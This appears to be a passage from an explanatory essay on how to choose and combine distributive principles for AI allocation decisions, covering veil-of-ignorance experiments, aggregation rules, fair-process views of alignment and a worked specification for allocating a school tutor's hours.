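Koster and colleagues worry that three poorer players can outvote one richer player, and suggest building protection for minorities into the objective. In this game, the majority had a reason not to favour itself too much, because it needed the richer player's contributions. Another AI, designed for purely self-interested players, produced a rule that paid mostly the poorer three when coins were unequal. The richer player stopped contributing, everyone lost, and 57.2% of players preferred the first AI's rule. A majority would have no such reason to hold back if the minority had nothing it needed.

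### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls's veil of ignorance deals with self-interest differently, by having people choose without knowing which position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used it in five studies with 2,508 participants.

Participants harvested trees for small bonuses in groups of four, in fields that ranged from poor to rich. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players in the best fields. Half of the design was a control condition, in which participants knew their field before they chose.

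In the first four studies, the veil made people more likely to help the worst off. It multiplied the odds of that choice by 9.3 in the first study, though with a very wide margin of error, and by 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 in the next three. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise the share of people making that choice from 50% to 72%. In the fifth study, the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", explained them only with charts, and found no reliable effect.

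People then received a new position and chose again. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst off and would now lose by it, 66% stuck with their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

This doesn't fit Harsanyi's observer, who should have picked the larger harvest because its average bonus was higher. Caution is a poor explanation, because nobody could win more than £1.50 from the harvest. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness explained 51%. But people gave their reasons after choosing, so they may have mentioned fairness partly to justify their choices.

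The experiment offered only two principles. Earlier laboratory work found support for combining a floor with maximisation, and many of these participants might have preferred that too. Weidinger and colleagues accept that what people choose can't prove which principle is right.

### Adding up views about adding up

Once people have stated their distributive views, someone has to combine them. Suppose three school governors favour α = 0, 0.5 and 2.5. In the original tutor example, they would give Ben 0, 3 and 7.9 hours respectively.

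| How the school combines their views | Ben's hours |
|---|---|
| Uses the middle α | 3 |
| Averages the hours they would give him | 3.6 |
| Uses the average α | 6 |

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asked 2,068 UK adults how important an extra unit of wellbeing is to people at different levels of wellbeing, and summarised the answers as α = 0.48. At that value, a unit counts about half as much for somebody with four times the wellbeing. The figure depends on a reasonable choice to use median regression, which gives extreme answers less pull than an ordinary average would. It also concerns wellbeing, so a school can't simply apply it to test points.

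In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe let people report how much they dislike inequality along with what they would gain. If Ana and Ben each counted every point of the gap between them as a loss of 0.3, the school would bring both to 9 points. At 0.2, it would give Ana all the hours. In both cases the designer still adds up everyone's numbers with equal weight, after adjusting them for each person's dislike of inequality.

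Min Kyung Lee and her co-authors, who described their WeBuildAI project in 2019, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of their own views about who should get a donation. Each model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Lee's team reported that both the procedure and the resulting distribution became fairer, but the team still had to choose a voting rule and decide how much each group's votes should count.

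Even collecting the views involves rationing, because an organisation that can afford only so many interviews has to decide whose preferences to learn well. *Who Should We Listen to More?* studies this allocation problem.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing lots to decide whose view prevails can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. In the proof, people want opposite things on one question and share a mild interest in another. Whoever wins the draw pursues the first and neglects the second. On average, the gains and losses from the first cancel out, and everyone misses the shared benefit.

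The regress is real, but moving from the governors' views to the ways of combining them can narrow the dispute even when it doesn't end it. The governors' views differed by 7.9 hours, while the results of the three ways of combining them differ by only 3.

### Fair treatment or the most welfare?

Some philosophers think the process of choosing matters more than the formula chosen. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims, in which the right principles are those that a fair process would produce. They argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow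 its users' intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these targets give too little guidance when several parties have a stake and don't justify the system to the people it affects.

A defender of maximising welfare can reply that results matter to people, however fair the process. If a fair process selects a rule under which more patients die, its fairness may not be much comfort to the families of those who die. Even a fair process may also need something like a measure of benefit to weigh one claim against another.

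Maximising welfare isn't a neutral target, because somebody must first decide whether to count exam points, healthy years or satisfied users, and much of the disagreement is about that choice. *Utilitarianism and Public Justification* describes the view that the principles behind coercive institutions must be justified by reasons that the people under them can recognise and accept. However, supporters of this view require such justification only for "reasonable" citizens, so they have to say who counts as reasonable.

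Fairness seems more useful for deciding who may choose among efficient splits, and welfare for checking what they choose. A school can let its governors decide whether Ben gets 3 hours or 5, and still reject a timetable that wastes 2 hours.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends putting less effort into involving people in training AI and more into holding AI accountable to them. People usually accept decisions by unelected health officials because elected bodies oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. Publishing an objective allows this kind of challenge, since a patient or a parent can then see what to object to.

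### Is it sometimes better to stay vague?

Explicit numbers can stop people from agreeing at all. As Manski notes, the US Constitution promises to promote the "general Welfare" but never defines it, and some signers might have refused to sign if it had. The kidney review took eleven years from its first hearings to a working system. Governors who all want to "help every pupil do their best" may disagree about whether α should be 1 or 2.

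A computer can't run on a vague aim, so someone further down the line has to turn it into numbers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how this happens in the training of language models. Developers write broad principles, and annotators judge which of two answers follows them better. When principles conflict, the annotators' choices decide which one takes priority, although nobody asked them to settle such conflicts and their choices receive little scrutiny.

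A middle course is to be exact only where it changes the result. In the example with diminishing returns, two governors who would weight Ben's points at 0.8 and 1.2 can agree to the same timetable without changing their views on the weight.

### Claims outside the formula

Some claims, such as a promise of 4 hours to Ben, don't depend on how much anyone benefits. The specification can list these separately, as limits on the allocations the formula may produce.

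*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on Broome's theory to argue for some randomness in automated decisions when people have conflicting claims to something that can't be divided. If Ana's claim to the summer course were twice as strong as Ben's, a lottery could give her two chances in three. The decision-maker would then have to write down who judged the strength of the claims and whether equal treatment means equal chances or equal results. Manski points out that Americans accept equal chances for jury service and tax audits, but expect people with identical finances to pay the same tax.

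### A specification for the tutor

The school with diminishing returns could write its choice on one page:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Measure | Points gained on the same test since the start of term |
| Time horizon | End of term, with a second test six months later |
| Aggregation rule | The largest product of the pupils' gains (α = 1) |
| Floor | At least 3 hours for every pupil in the scheme |
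| People left out | Cal, pupils who didn't ask for help, and the pupils' families |
| Grounds for changing the rule | The three tests below |

The rule gives Ana 7 hours and Ben 5, for gains of 63 and 20 points, a total 4 points below the largest possible. The head can explain the choice by saying that Ben's fifth hour raises his gain by 11%, while losing that hour lowers Ana's by about 7%.

The floor guards against bad estimates. If the school wrongly believed that Ben learned nothing after his second hour, maximising the product would give him only 2 hours. The guaranteed third hour would let the school discover its mistake.

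Cal is still ill, and including him would make every product zero, so the school leaves him out of the formula and promises him hours next term. Pupils who didn't ask for help have a weight of zero. The school records this on the page because some of them may never have heard about the tutor.

The first test is whether the school's estimates are right. If Ben's fifth hour turns out to add less than about 1.4 points instead of 2, the school's own rule favours giving Ana 8 hours and Ben 4. The second test is whether points are the right measure. If points rise but classwork doesn't improve, or the gains have disappeared six months later, the school has been maximising the wrong thing.

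The third test checks the value judgement. Before the next timetable, the school shows governors and parents the efficient splits with the pupils' names removed, so that no parent knows which pupil is theirs. If two thirds of the group prefer a different split, the school changes the rule. The page also records who set the two-thirds threshold.
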